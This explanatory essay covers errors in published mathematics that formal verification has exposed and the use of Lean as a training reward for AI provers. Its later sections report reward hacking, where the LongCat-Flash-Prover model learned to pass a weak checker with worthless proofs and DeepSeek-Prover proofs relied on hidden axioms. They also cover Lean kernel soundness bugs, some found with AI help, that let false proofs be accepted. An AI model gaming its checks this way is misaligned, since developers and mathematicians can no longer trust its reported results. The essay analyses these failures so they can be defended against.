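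Buzzard's announcement of a May 2025 talk, *Formalizing Fermat* (2025), lists holes in "some old mathematics" among the unexpected consequences of his project. The mistake also shows that formalization can't always be just translation. In an online discussion, *Ongoing Lean formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, someone asked why an AI system couldn't simply translate the existing proof into Lean, and another reader replied with a link to Buzzard's report.

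### A false theorem about Higgs fields

*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) proved that a standard test in particle physics is wrong. The two-Higgs-doublet model is a popular extension of the Standard Model that has two Higgs fields instead of one. Its potential gives an energy for each combination of field values, and physicists need to know whether the potential is stable, meaning that the energy has a lower limit. Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published the test for stability in 2006, and it became a standard reference.

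The values of the two fields affect the energy through a positive number *K* and a direction **k** = (*k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃), whose length is at most 1. Apart from the case where both fields are zero, the energy is

*V* = *K J*₂(**k**) + *K*² *J*₄(**k**).

The functions *J*₂ and *J*₄ depend on the details of the model. In a fixed direction they are two numbers, so *V* is a quadratic in *K*. If *J*₄ is positive, the squared term dominates as *K* grows, and the energy has a lower limit. If *J*₄ is zero, the energy has a lower limit only when *J*₂ is at least zero. The 2006 paper claimed that a potential is stable exactly when every direction meets one of these conditions.

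Every stable potential does pass, but some unstable ones pass too. Each direction can have its own lower limit while these limits get lower and lower as the direction changes, so that no single limit works for all of them. Tooby-Smith found a potential with

*J*₂ = *k*₂ and *J*₄ = (1 − *k*₁)².

Here *J*₄ is never negative, and it is zero only when *k*₁ = 1. In that case *k*₂ must be 0 because the length of **k** is at most 1, so every direction passes. But when *k*₁ = cos θ, *k*₂ = −sin θ and *k*₃ = 0 for a small angle θ, the lowest energy is −*J*₂²/(4*J*₄), or roughly −1/θ². This is about −100 when θ is 0.1 radians and about −10,000 when θ is 0.01, so no single lower bound holds for all directions.

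Tooby-Smith checked a version of this counterexample and a correct test in Lean. The new test requires a single constant *c* such that, in every direction, *J*₄ is at least zero and *J*₂² ≤ 4*cJ*₄ whenever *J*₂ is negative. This keeps the energy from falling below −*c*. The new test is harder to use because one has to find a constant that works for all directions instead of checking each direction separately.

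The mistake matters little for physics. It affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many authors look only at the *J*₄ part, where the 2006 results remain correct. Tooby-Smith does not expect it to change much of the later work. Still, the theorem is false as stated, and he knew of no one who had questioned it in the literature.

He also wasn't looking for an error. He picked this paper because its mathematical style made it seem easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong. He believes the error is the first serious one that formalization has found in a physics paper. Since this was one of the first physics research papers that anyone tried to formalize, he worries that there are many more such errors.

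This is a reasonable worry but a poor basis for an estimate. If this was the only failure among the first five papers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers with such an error would run from about 0.5 percent to over 70 percent, even if those five were a random sample. Failures are also easier to hear about, because a project that finds a false theorem gets more attention than one that confirms a known result.

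### Whole books formalized by AI

AI systems can now formalize enough mathematics to make a proper count of errors possible. The largest example so far is the Stacks Project, an open reference work that Johan de Jong started in 2005 on algebraic geometry and related subjects. In November 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized it. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or around 2,100 per page.

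UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports the verification's coverage in pages and lines and describes the result as a foundation for new proofs. It doesn't give the number of errors in the source, but that isn't evidence that there were none. An error count from a project of this size could have told us a lot about how many errors a good reference work contains.

Such a project could easily lose track of errors. If a printed proof fails but the theorem is true, an AI agent can find another proof, and Lean will accept it without any sign that the original was wrong. Roby's mistake could have gone unnoticed this way. If the printed theorem is false, the agent has to change it, for instance by adding a condition. Someone would notice the change only by comparing the formal statement with the printed one, and few people will do this for thousands of pages. To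 measure the error rate, a project would have to record every statement its agents changed and every printed argument they abandoned, and then have specialists check the list.

Even with such a record, the Stacks Project would make published proofs look more reliable than they are. Mathematicians have used and added to it for two decades, so it has had far more readers than an ordinary paper.

Axiom Math has reported an error found through another project, EconLib, which formalizes economic theory. According to Fortune, the company found a broken proof that economists had taught for 50 years and that supports later work, including guidelines for judging company mergers. This is the company's claim about its own product. The theorem may still be true even if the proof is broken, and the merger guidelines would be undermined only if the theorem were false.

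### Why famous theorems are a poor sample

Freek Wiedijk keeps a list of 100 theorems as a challenge for proof assistants. *FLT* (2026), a September post on Buzzard's blog Xena, noted that the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem had completed the list. None of the 100 theorems turned out to be false. If the list were a random sample of published theorems, this would be good evidence that fewer than 3 percent of them are false, because at a 3 percent error rate, about 95 out of 100 such samples would include at least one false theorem.

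The theorems are on the list because they are famous. Most have been in textbooks for generations and many have several independent proofs, while an ordinary research paper may have had only one referee.

The choice of long proofs to formalize is just as selective. Buzzard (2026) said in an April talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, that people who formalize mathematics have always picked targets that look impressive but are within reach of their tools. The Kepler conjecture, the four colour theorem and the odd order theorem have long proofs but are about simple objects such as spheres, maps and finite groups.

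Buzzard said that companies working on autoformalization were choosing their targets the same way, because they needed to show that their software worked. A group at Meta had just formalized a 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics in a week, but each definition in that book takes only a line or two of Lean. He said AI could not yet formalize an arbitrary textbook of that length. AI systems overcame much of this limitation within months, since their work on Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project required much harder definitions. But people still decide which texts to formalize, and so far they have mostly chosen ones that everybody trusts.

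Postdoctoral researchers in Buzzard's group have stated 50 important recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean, which may become a better sample. These theorems have not had decades of use, so it would be informative to learn how many of their published proofs can be formalized without correction. Even so, the result would be better evidence about the best journals than about mathematics as a whole.

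In the known cases, experts were right about the result but wrong about the written argument. The Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem were true despite serious gaps in their proofs, and so were the results that depended on Voevodsky's lemma and on Roby's construction.

This makes sense, since mathematicians rarely believe a theorem only because they have checked every line of its proof. They also know special cases, similar theorems and consequences that turned out to be correct, and a wrong step in one proof doesn't undermine that evidence. The Higgs theorem fails only for borderline potentials, and there was less such evidence about those because physicists seldom need to consider them.

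Four of the six cases above had repairable proofs, and the other two theorems were false. These cases may overstate how often a flawed proof can be repaired. Formalizers prefer theorems that everyone believes, so the errors they find are mostly in proofs of true theorems. Authors and referees may also drop a false claim before anyone else hears of it. The six cases were chosen because they are well known, so they don't give an error rate.

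Expert belief is less reliable when there is no proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Although this was not an error in an accepted proof, it shows that specialists can be wrong about a result even after decades of thinking about it. Experts' good record with accepted proofs is therefore probably due in large part to the proofs themselves, including those that contain mistakes.

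### Results "known to the experts"

Buzzard worries more about steps that nobody has written down than about mistakes like Roby's. He says some papers in number theory assume results that are "known to the experts". A reader outside that small group may not be able to find a proof or even an exact statement. He hopes that AI systems will flag every incomplete argument in this literature, above all in the Langlands program, a large network of theorems and conjectures that includes some of the mathematics behind Fermat's Last Theorem.

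Xena writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that about nine years earlier he had realised he no longer trusted many mathematicians on technical details. He says working with proof assistants has made him more paranoid about the literature than most of his colleagues. He was 99.9 percent sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, while most number theorists were 100 percent sure.

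His colleagues have a good case. Experts learn a subject by working through examples, talking to one another and finding out which arguments are reliable, as well as by reading papers. This knowledge usually lets them fix an error when one turns up, as with the flawed proofs that Granville discusses. On this view, the printed proof is a guide for people who could rebuild the argument themselves, so a false step does limited harm.

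The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem went as both sides expected. According to Xena, it followed the early literature faithfully, and mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new from it about whether the theorem is true. Success was almost certain under either estimate, so this one case can't show whether 99.9 or 100 percent was better. It also tests a part of number theory that many people have studied closely, while Buzzard worries mainly about newer results that only a few people understand.

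The mistake about divided powers gives some support to each side. The experts were right that the theory was sound, and a correct argument was already in print. But a reader who followed the original proof would have reached a false formula and needed to know where else to look. Unwritten knowledge protects a field only while the people who have it are still around to ask. A student working alone or an AI system formalizing a paper has only the written argument.

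## Formal checking as a training reward for AI, 2020 to 2026

Hales and Scholze used proof assistants to check whether particular proofs were correct. AI developers also use them to train provers, which are AI systems that write formal proofs. Lean accepts or rejects each proof automatically, so a company can grade millions of attempts without paying a mathematician to read them.

### The training loop

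A typical training loop repeats four steps.

1. A program draws a formal statement from a large collection.
2. The model, usually a language model, writes several attempted proofs.
3. Lean checks each attempt, and the program turns the result into a reward, for example 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one.
4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce text like the accepted proofs and less likely to produce text like the rejected ones.

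Training programs commonly do the last step by comparing each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the model writes eight proofs of a statement and Lean accepts two. The average reward is 0.25, so the accepted proofs are 0.75 above average and the rejected ones 0.25 below, and the program adjusts the model accordingly. If Lean accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that statement.

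Training on statements of medium difficulty therefore makes sense. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) kept only statements that the starting model proved in one eighth to one half of its attempts. This left about 3,800 statements for one starting model and 1,700 for another.

Some rewards also favour certain accepted proofs over others. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that loses a point for every step it takes. A one-line proof of a vacuous statement would therefore score higher than a long proof of a real theorem.

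### From GPT-f to the provers of 2026

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-f showed that a language model could write useful proof steps. In 2022 OpenAI trained a prover in rounds, adding the new proofs from each round to the training data for the next. After eight rounds it proved 41.2 percent of miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems. The previous best was 29.3 percent.

A prover needs a supply of statements to train on because it can't play against itself as a chess program can. OpenAI collected statements of varying difficulty by hand. Google DeepMind instead had an AI system translate about 1 million informal problems into about 80 million formal versions. AlphaProof tried to prove some of these statements and disprove others, and learned from both the proofs and the disproofs it found.

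At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold (Google DeepMind, 2024). The computation took days, far longer than human contestants get.

Later provers improved quickly. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists a miniF2F score of 99.6 percent for ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which leaves little room to measure further progress on that test. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's prover Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems, and two systems solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. One of the two, Axiom Math's AxiomProver, solved eight during the competition itself, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

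Provers have since moved on to research mathematics. According to the same timeline, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus proved nine problems posed by Erdős, a result announced in May 2026. By 2 October, 40 of the 50 recent *Annals* theorems that Buzzard's group had stated in Lean had accepted formal proofs, all from Axiom Math's prover. By 23 November, that prover had also solved 264 problems on Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*.

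The leaderboard shows what people can now produce with AI, but it is not a controlled comparison, because entrants can use any amount of computing time and human help. Some entrants also build on general-purpose language models, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from proof rewards.

### Flawed statements

The Liquid Tensor Experiment team proved one theorem and wrote a folder of tests to show that its definitions were right, but nobody can check 80 million statements this carefully.

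Even statements that people wrote by hand for AI tests contain many errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40 percent of miniF2F's formal statements, and most of the problems were easier in their formal versions than in the original competitions. FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems, held 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections.

The *Annals* statements show that specialists make mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the 50 statements in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* and reviewed each one by hand. They then had AI systems audit the files, which found mistakes in 11. The group corrected these before publishing the collection, and nobody has reported another since.

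In seven further cases, the audit found that the published theorem itself lacked a condition. One theorem gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ but doesn't exclude ℓ = 1. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm is zero but the quantity being bounded is positive, so the inequality fails. Most readers would assume such a condition without noticing, but Lean cannot accept a proof of the theorem unless the theorem states it.

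Machine translations have often been less accurate. For *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Their own system, built on GPT-5.2, produced 198 translations that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well-formed statements. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these, or 27 percent, did not match the textbook statements.

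More of the system's translations compiled, mostly because it could read Lean's error messages and try again. But nearly half of the extra translations that compiled failed the test for faithfulness. An edit that makes a statement compile can easily change its meaning.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same 227 statements. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of the 454 attempts, and a review found only 4 translation errors among those 54, which is less than 1 percent of all attempts. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because the review did not cover translations that the judge had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own translations. The *Annals* audit also suggests that textbook statements are easier to translate than research.

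AlphaProof's training data came from an older translator. According to an online summary of the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the translator succeeded on the first attempt 60 percent of the time.

A flawed statement can be harder to prove than the original, or even impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 statements that they had shown to be defective, and neither prover solved any. With the repaired statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Repairs to another collection, ProofNet, lowered the provers' scores because many of its flawed statements had been too easy. The two effects can partly cancel, so a believable score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

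### How many rewards go to flawed statements

Flawed statements can account for a much larger share of the rewards than of the collection. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 statements are flawed, and the prover solves 60 percent of the flawed ones, because many of them are easy, and 20 percent of the sound ones. If each solved statement brings the same reward, 30 of the 220 rewards, or about 14 percent, come from flawed statements.

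The 50 flawed statements then earn 30 rewards and the 950 sound ones earn 190. Flawed statements receive 30 of the 220 rewards, or about 14 percent. More generally, if *f* is the share of flawed statements and the prover solves a share *a* of these and a share *b* of the sound ones, the share of rewards that go to flawed statements is

*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

Vetting the statements before training reduces this share. The table shows two possible results.

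| Vetting | Rewards for flawed statements | Rewards for sound statements | Share for flawed statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 190 | 13.6% |
| Removes 80% of flawed statements and no sound ones | 6 | 190 | 3.1% |
| Removes 90% of flawed statements and half of the sound ones | 3 | 95 | 3.1% |

The stricter vetting in the last row lets through half as many flawed statements but does not lower their share of the rewards, because it also rejects half of the sound ones. Such false alarms also happen in practice. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in formal statements, it caught 91 percent of them, but about three quarters of its alarms were false.

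Careful vetting is also more expensive. *Fyan* (2026) describes an audit that compares an informal text with its formal version piece by piece. The audit costs about 0.15 yuan per statement, compared with 0.007 yuan for asking a model directly. Auditing 80 million statements this way would cost about 12 million yuan. A large company could afford this, but it would still be relying on a model's judgment.

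A better translator can help as much as vetting. Without vetting, flawed statements would account for more than half of the rewards at the GPT-5.2 system's 27 percent error rate. If only 1 percent of the statements were flawed and the solving rates stayed the same, they would account for about 3 percent.

The assumed 60 percent solve rate matters just as much. If half of the flawed statements were impossible to prove and the prover solved 60 percent of the rest, the share in the original example would fall from 14 to about 7 percent. Choosing statements of medium difficulty also helps. A prover that finds a contradiction in a statement's hypotheses will succeed on nearly every attempt, and a rule like the one in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* then removes the statement as too easy.

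Hubert and colleagues argue that unfaithful translations are still useful for training, because each one is a valid formal problem that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. This is mostly right. A correct proof of the wrong theorem still uses real mathematics, and a prover that learns to look for contradictory hypotheses will find none in a sound statement. AlphaProof also improved steadily on test problems that people had formalized by hand, so it evidently learned something useful from its imperfect training data. The 14 percent in the example is therefore mainly wasted effort.

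Flawed statements do more harm when people treat an accepted proof as evidence about the informal problem, as in a test score or a claim to have solved an open problem. They are also more dangerous if one system writes both the statement and the proof and earns a reward when Lean accepts the proof. The easiest way to earn that reward is to write a statement that is easy to prove, so training would push the system towards unfaithful translations.

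### Faults in the checking

In AI training, a model earns the reward for anything it does that gets a proof accepted, and training then makes it do that more often. The members of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, by contrast, wanted to know whether Scholze's theorem was true, so they would have gained nothing from a fake proof. Flyspeck paid for accepted proofs, but Hales took precautions against abuse.

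About 80 steps into one stage of training *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, the share of proofs that passed jumped. The developers found that their checking program tested only whether the file compiled and whether the target theorem was unchanged. The model could add anything around the theorem, and some additions made worthless proofs pass.

At step 100 the developers tested the model on 1,024 training problems. It passed the old checks, which determined its reward, on 97.6 percent of them but passed a stricter check on only 27.9 percent. The developers closed the loopholes and resumed training from step 80. Sixteen steps later, the new version passed the stricter check on 48.7 percent of the problems, although its score under the old checks was much lower.

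Some of the problem remained after the repair. Roughly 29 percent of the new version's proofs that passed the old checks still failed the stricter one. Some of these may be legitimate proofs that the stricter check rejected because their text contained features it treats as suspicious.

The likely explanation is that the model produced a few such proofs by chance, they earned rewards, and training made them more common. Once they were common they earned more rewards, which would explain the sudden rise. This explanation does not assume that the model intended to deceive anyone.

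A fault in the checking is more harmful than a flawed statement for two reasons. First, the prover can use the fault on every statement instead of just one. This is how 71 percent of the accepted proofs could be worthless, compared with only 14 percent in the example above. Second, the prover learns no mathematics from a fake proof, because it doesn't prove anything.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) found more faulty proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, besides the three claimed proofs that passed because of a bug in Lean. They ran the smaller version of the model on 659 Putnam problems and examined every proof that compiled. Some contained no visible `sorry`, but Lean's list of axioms showed that they depended on one.

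Vamshi and Yang had to remove 4 proofs when they allowed 32 attempts per problem, and 8 when they allowed 128. When they used Lean's verdicts to steer the search towards promising attempts, they had to remove 11 and 19. They do not attribute the difference to the search method. But a search that stops at the first accepted proof also selects for anything that gets past the checker, even without further training.

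Although small compared with 659, these numbers are large relative to how many problems the model can really prove. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists its success rate on Putnam problems as 1.4 percent with 32 attempts, or about nine problems. The two experiments used different set-ups, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but even four false successes could badly distort such a score.

Test collections can also contain loopholes. Half of the certified defects that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found were unsound axioms in one collection, ProverBench.

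Developers can close all of these loopholes with existing tools, such as comparator and Lean's list of axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks during training as well as in tests. This is sensible, because a check after training will catch fake proofs but won't stop the model from learning to write them.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Scholze trusted the formal proof of his theorem partly because he recognized his own ideas in it. An AI system may find a proof, formalize it and have it accepted without anyone understanding why it works.

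*LeanMarathon* (2026) argues that formal proof matters most when an argument comes from an AI system, because prose is then a poor guarantee that the argument is correct. Its system formalized seven theorems from two papers whose proofs AI had helped to find, and proved 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. People supplied the seven target statements in a separate file.

A referee who reads an AI-written proof cannot rely on the author's reputation or ask the author what a step means, and may not spot a wrong argument if it is well written. These are good reasons to check the steps formally. But if nobody understands the proof, nobody is likely to notice that it is too simple for the theorem it is supposed to prove, so trust in the result depends entirely on whether the target statements are correct.

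Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 by itself, but the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The same effort also found a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480.

This warning sign works only if someone looks at the proof and knows roughly how hard it should be. In July 2026, Lean FRO's leaderboard received a 1.2-million-line proof that Erdős's conjecture about unit distances is false. People helped produce it, but hardly anyone will read a proof that long, and a suspiciously easy step would be very hard to find.

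Experts also know what other people have already proved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) discusses several Erdős problems for which GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs in January 2026 that Aristotle then formalized. One of these, Problem 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Olympiad. The formal proof was still correct, but it did not settle an open problem.

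### Comparison with models that grade prose

The main alternative to a proof reward is to have the prover write ordinary prose and another model grade it. Supporters of formal checking can reply to all the cases above that such a grader is much easier to fool. A proof passes in Lean only if every inference is valid, whereas a model may give full marks to a wrong step because it is well written. Vamshi and Yang mention earlier work in which language models learned to exploit weaknesses in the models grading them.

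The documented failures mostly support this reply. The fake proofs from LongCat and DeepSeek got past the software around Lean's kernel, and the bug behind the DeepSeek proofs has since been fixed. The flaws found in Lean's checkers in the summer of 2026 are more serious, but they are also specific bugs that programmers can find and repair. Programmers can't repair a model's judgment this way because it isn't a list of rules they can inspect.

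Zhang and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence on how well models judge mathematics. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether formal statements were faithful translations, and accepted one only if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample, the resulting verdicts matched those of the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. An expert examined 70 accepted translations and disagreed with three.

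This is a good result, particularly as the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. But an error rate of 4 percent among accepted answers is far too high for a training reward, because training would make those errors more common. Adding Gemini as a second judge helped little, since it accepted 98.7 percent of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The judges were also inconsistent. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one translation and rejected another that Lean proved equivalent.

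The experiment tested statements rather than proofs, so it doesn't measure how often a model would accept a wrong proof. A proof has many more steps that can go wrong, which suggests grading one is harder. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the strongest models, and newer ones may be better judges.

The best evidence against relying on formal checking is that AI systems have done very well without it. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, with proofs in ordinary language. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the competition's own officials graded Google DeepMind's. The results show that a system can write excellent proofs without Lean, but they don't show that a model could have replaced the human graders.

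One advantage of a grader that reads prose is that it has the original question and could reject an answer to a different problem. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so a person or a model must compare that statement with the original question. In large-scale training, a model usually does this. Most systems that use a proof reward therefore still depend on a model's judgment, but only for the statement. Checking the statement is a much smaller job than grading the whole proof, and people can do it instead when the result matters.

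Developers can easily forget how much they rely on this judgment. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports near-perfect scores for translating problems into Lean, including 100 percent on miniF2F. But it measured them with the same two checks used to select its training data, one of which was a model's judgment of whether the meanings matched. The scores may partly reflect how well the system has learned to pass that model's check. When the developers thought an official test statement was wrong, they also replaced it with their own system's translation before testing how well the system could prove it.

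Google DeepMind was more careful with AlphaProof, which it tested on problems that people had formalized by hand.

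## Flaws in Lean's checkers found in summer 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. He had written it with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it because it exploited a soundness bug in the kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, also accepted it.

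### The Collatz episode

The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Repeatedly applying the rule, starting from 6, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, so a real disproof would have to show that some number never does.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut Kumar's code down to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would also have proved the Collatz conjecture. Gopinathan reported the bug as issue #14576. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it in Lean 4.32.2 the same day. Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

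Kumar probably knew that the disproof was bogus. The release note from Lean (2026) credits him with discovering the bug. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post about a bet, he used the bug "cheekily" to publicize his new company, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could see the cheat. If so, the episode demonstrated the bug but doesn't show that a false proof can fool careful reviewers. The bet is about whether one will do so within a year.

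### The missing check

Lean's kernel checks definitions of new types as well as inferences. Users define an inductive type by listing rules for building its elements. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide, explains that the kernel checks these rules and generates the rule for reasoning about each new type.

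Some definitions are nested, which means that the new type appears inside another type. A family tree, for instance, consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. To handle the list, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a list that can hold only family trees. An outer type can have phantom parameters, which are inputs that its elements never use. The kernel dropped these inputs when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked them. Someone could therefore put in a meaningless expression, such as one that uses a number as a function, and exploit it to prove `False`.

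Writing a definition in the usual way would not have triggered this bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what users type into the kernel's language, checks all the inputs and would have caught the bad expression. To reach the bug, someone had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura calls it an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory, meaning that a kernel that followed the theory correctly would have rejected the proof.

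The kernel can stop bad proofs produced by faulty tactics only if it checks everything it receives, and here it did not. Comparator uses the same kernel for its final check, so it did not help either.

Comparator does protect against some kernel bugs. Patrick Hulin had found one with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. To exploit it, a malicious program has to run in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release note, such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator keeps the submitter's programs away from its final check, so Hulin's bug did not affect it. In Kumar's disproof, by contrast, the nonsensical expression was part of the proof itself, so it reached the final check along with the rest of the proof.

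### How one proof passed two checkers

Nanoda did check the phantom inputs, but the old version had a different flaw, in how it handled projections. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a larger object, such as the first coordinate of a point. It names the object's type, and the old nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this flaw, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited both flaws with an expression that the official kernel didn't check and that the old nanoda checked but wrongly accepted.

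Carneiro's checker Lean4Lean might not have caught the false proof either. It ports its code for inductive types from the official kernel, so it contained the same bug. Carneiro presented Lean4Lean in 2024, which suggests the bug was already about two years old.

Using several checkers protects better against honest mistakes than against someone trying to get a false proof accepted. In November the Hindustan Times gave the usual argument for it, that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another. If two checkers each miss one honest mistake in a thousand, and they fail independently, both miss only one in a million. But an attacker can use a different bug in each checker, if one proof can exploit both. If each checker independently has a 50% chance of containing an undiscovered bug, there is a 25% chance that both do, and a good enough search could find the pair.

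De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. That is fair for the Collatz case, since the current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. A later bug is harder to square with his argument. The Lean project reports that nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited it, apparently because both programs contained the same mistake.

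The later bug was in how the kernel distinguishes proofs from data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, you can prove that some whole number is smaller than 2 by giving either 0 or 1 as an example, and the two proofs count as equal. The kernel therefore must not let anyone extract the example from the proof, because that would make 0 equal to 1. Before allowing an extraction, it checks whether the object is a proof. When the kernel could not simplify the object's type far enough to tell, it treated the object as data and allowed the extraction instead of rejecting the expression.

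Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have this bug, so it would probably have caught the later bug. An up-to-date nanoda catches the Collatz bug. This is a good reason to use more than two checkers, but an extra checker helps less the more code and assumptions it shares with the others.

### Coincidence or a common cause

The two flaws behind the Collatz disproof became known about a week apart. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only recently become available.

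Kumar's doubt is reasonable, because the nanoda fix came out around 21 July, four days before he published. A model with access to the web could have read about the flaw and used it. Breitner's idea better explains the summer as a whole, since AI also helped find Hulin's bug and a third one, which the security company Trail of Bits described in September. But people also look harder for bugs after someone finds one, and three cases are too few to separate the two effects.

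If the timing was a coincidence, two checkers will rarely have exploitable flaws at the same time, and the usual argument for using two is still mostly sound. If Breitner is right, each new generation of models may expose flaws in every checker at about the same time. Users would need to be especially careful just after a stronger model comes out. It would help if developers used the new model to look for flaws in the checkers before other people had access to it.

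### A Fermat proof that used compiled code

In September 2026, a month after Anthropic announced its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a “proof” only a few lines long. Lean 4.33.1 showed check marks beside it. The company had found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review.

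The bug was in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If someone asks for a piece at an enormous position, beyond the end of the text, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives an empty text. The compiled version, which the computer runs when speed matters, returned the whole text. Lean could therefore use ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece was empty and the compiled code to prove that it was not.

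The kernel had no flaw here. The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, and it adds an axiom recording that the proof depends on the result. `#print axioms` listed this axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, alongside the three standard ones, so anyone who ran the command could see that the proof depended on the compiler. The Collatz bug was more dangerous because it got past even comparator, which checks the axioms.

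Lean's guide to checking proofs lists `Lean.trustCompiler` as the axiom that marks the use of compiled code. The axiom in the Trail of Bits example has a different name, so it is safer to question every axiom beyond the standard three than to look for a particular one.

About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory error behind the bug, and the team merged it after roughly three hours. It took five days to make the compiled code agree with the logical definition everywhere.

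### Soundness bugs before 2026

Lean had a similar problem with compiled code in October 2023. Tomas Skrivan and Scott Morrison discussed a trick that let a proof run a program with side effects, such as reading random data. Such a program can give different answers for the same input, which Lean's logic does not allow a function to do. Morrison changed a definition involved to block the trick.

Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, mentions bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and warns that "a new and monstrous bug" could turn up tomorrow. Coq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. According to Broekhoff (2025), nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the version that the Liquid Tensor Experiment used. Lean 4, which was officially released in 2023, added several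 features to the kernel.

Despite these bugs, none of the large human projects had to withdraw its theorem. Hales's and Scholze's teams already had informal proofs to follow, and a step that worked only because of a bug would have looked strange to someone who knew the argument. People were also unlikely to trigger several of the bugs, which appear only in code that nobody would write for an ordinary proof.

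This record gives less reassurance about provers trained with proof rewards, which can learn to exploit faults in the checking, as LongCat did. Lean 3's clean record may also mean that few people searched its kernel for ways to prove a contradiction. In 2026 people with strong AI models searched Lean 4 and soon found bugs.

Proofs that a kernel accepted before a bug was fixed may still be correct, and the repaired kernel can check them again. In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel accepts all of mathlib in about 34 minutes of computing time. So mathlib's proofs don't depend on any of the bugs fixed by that version.

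### Safer ways to check a proof

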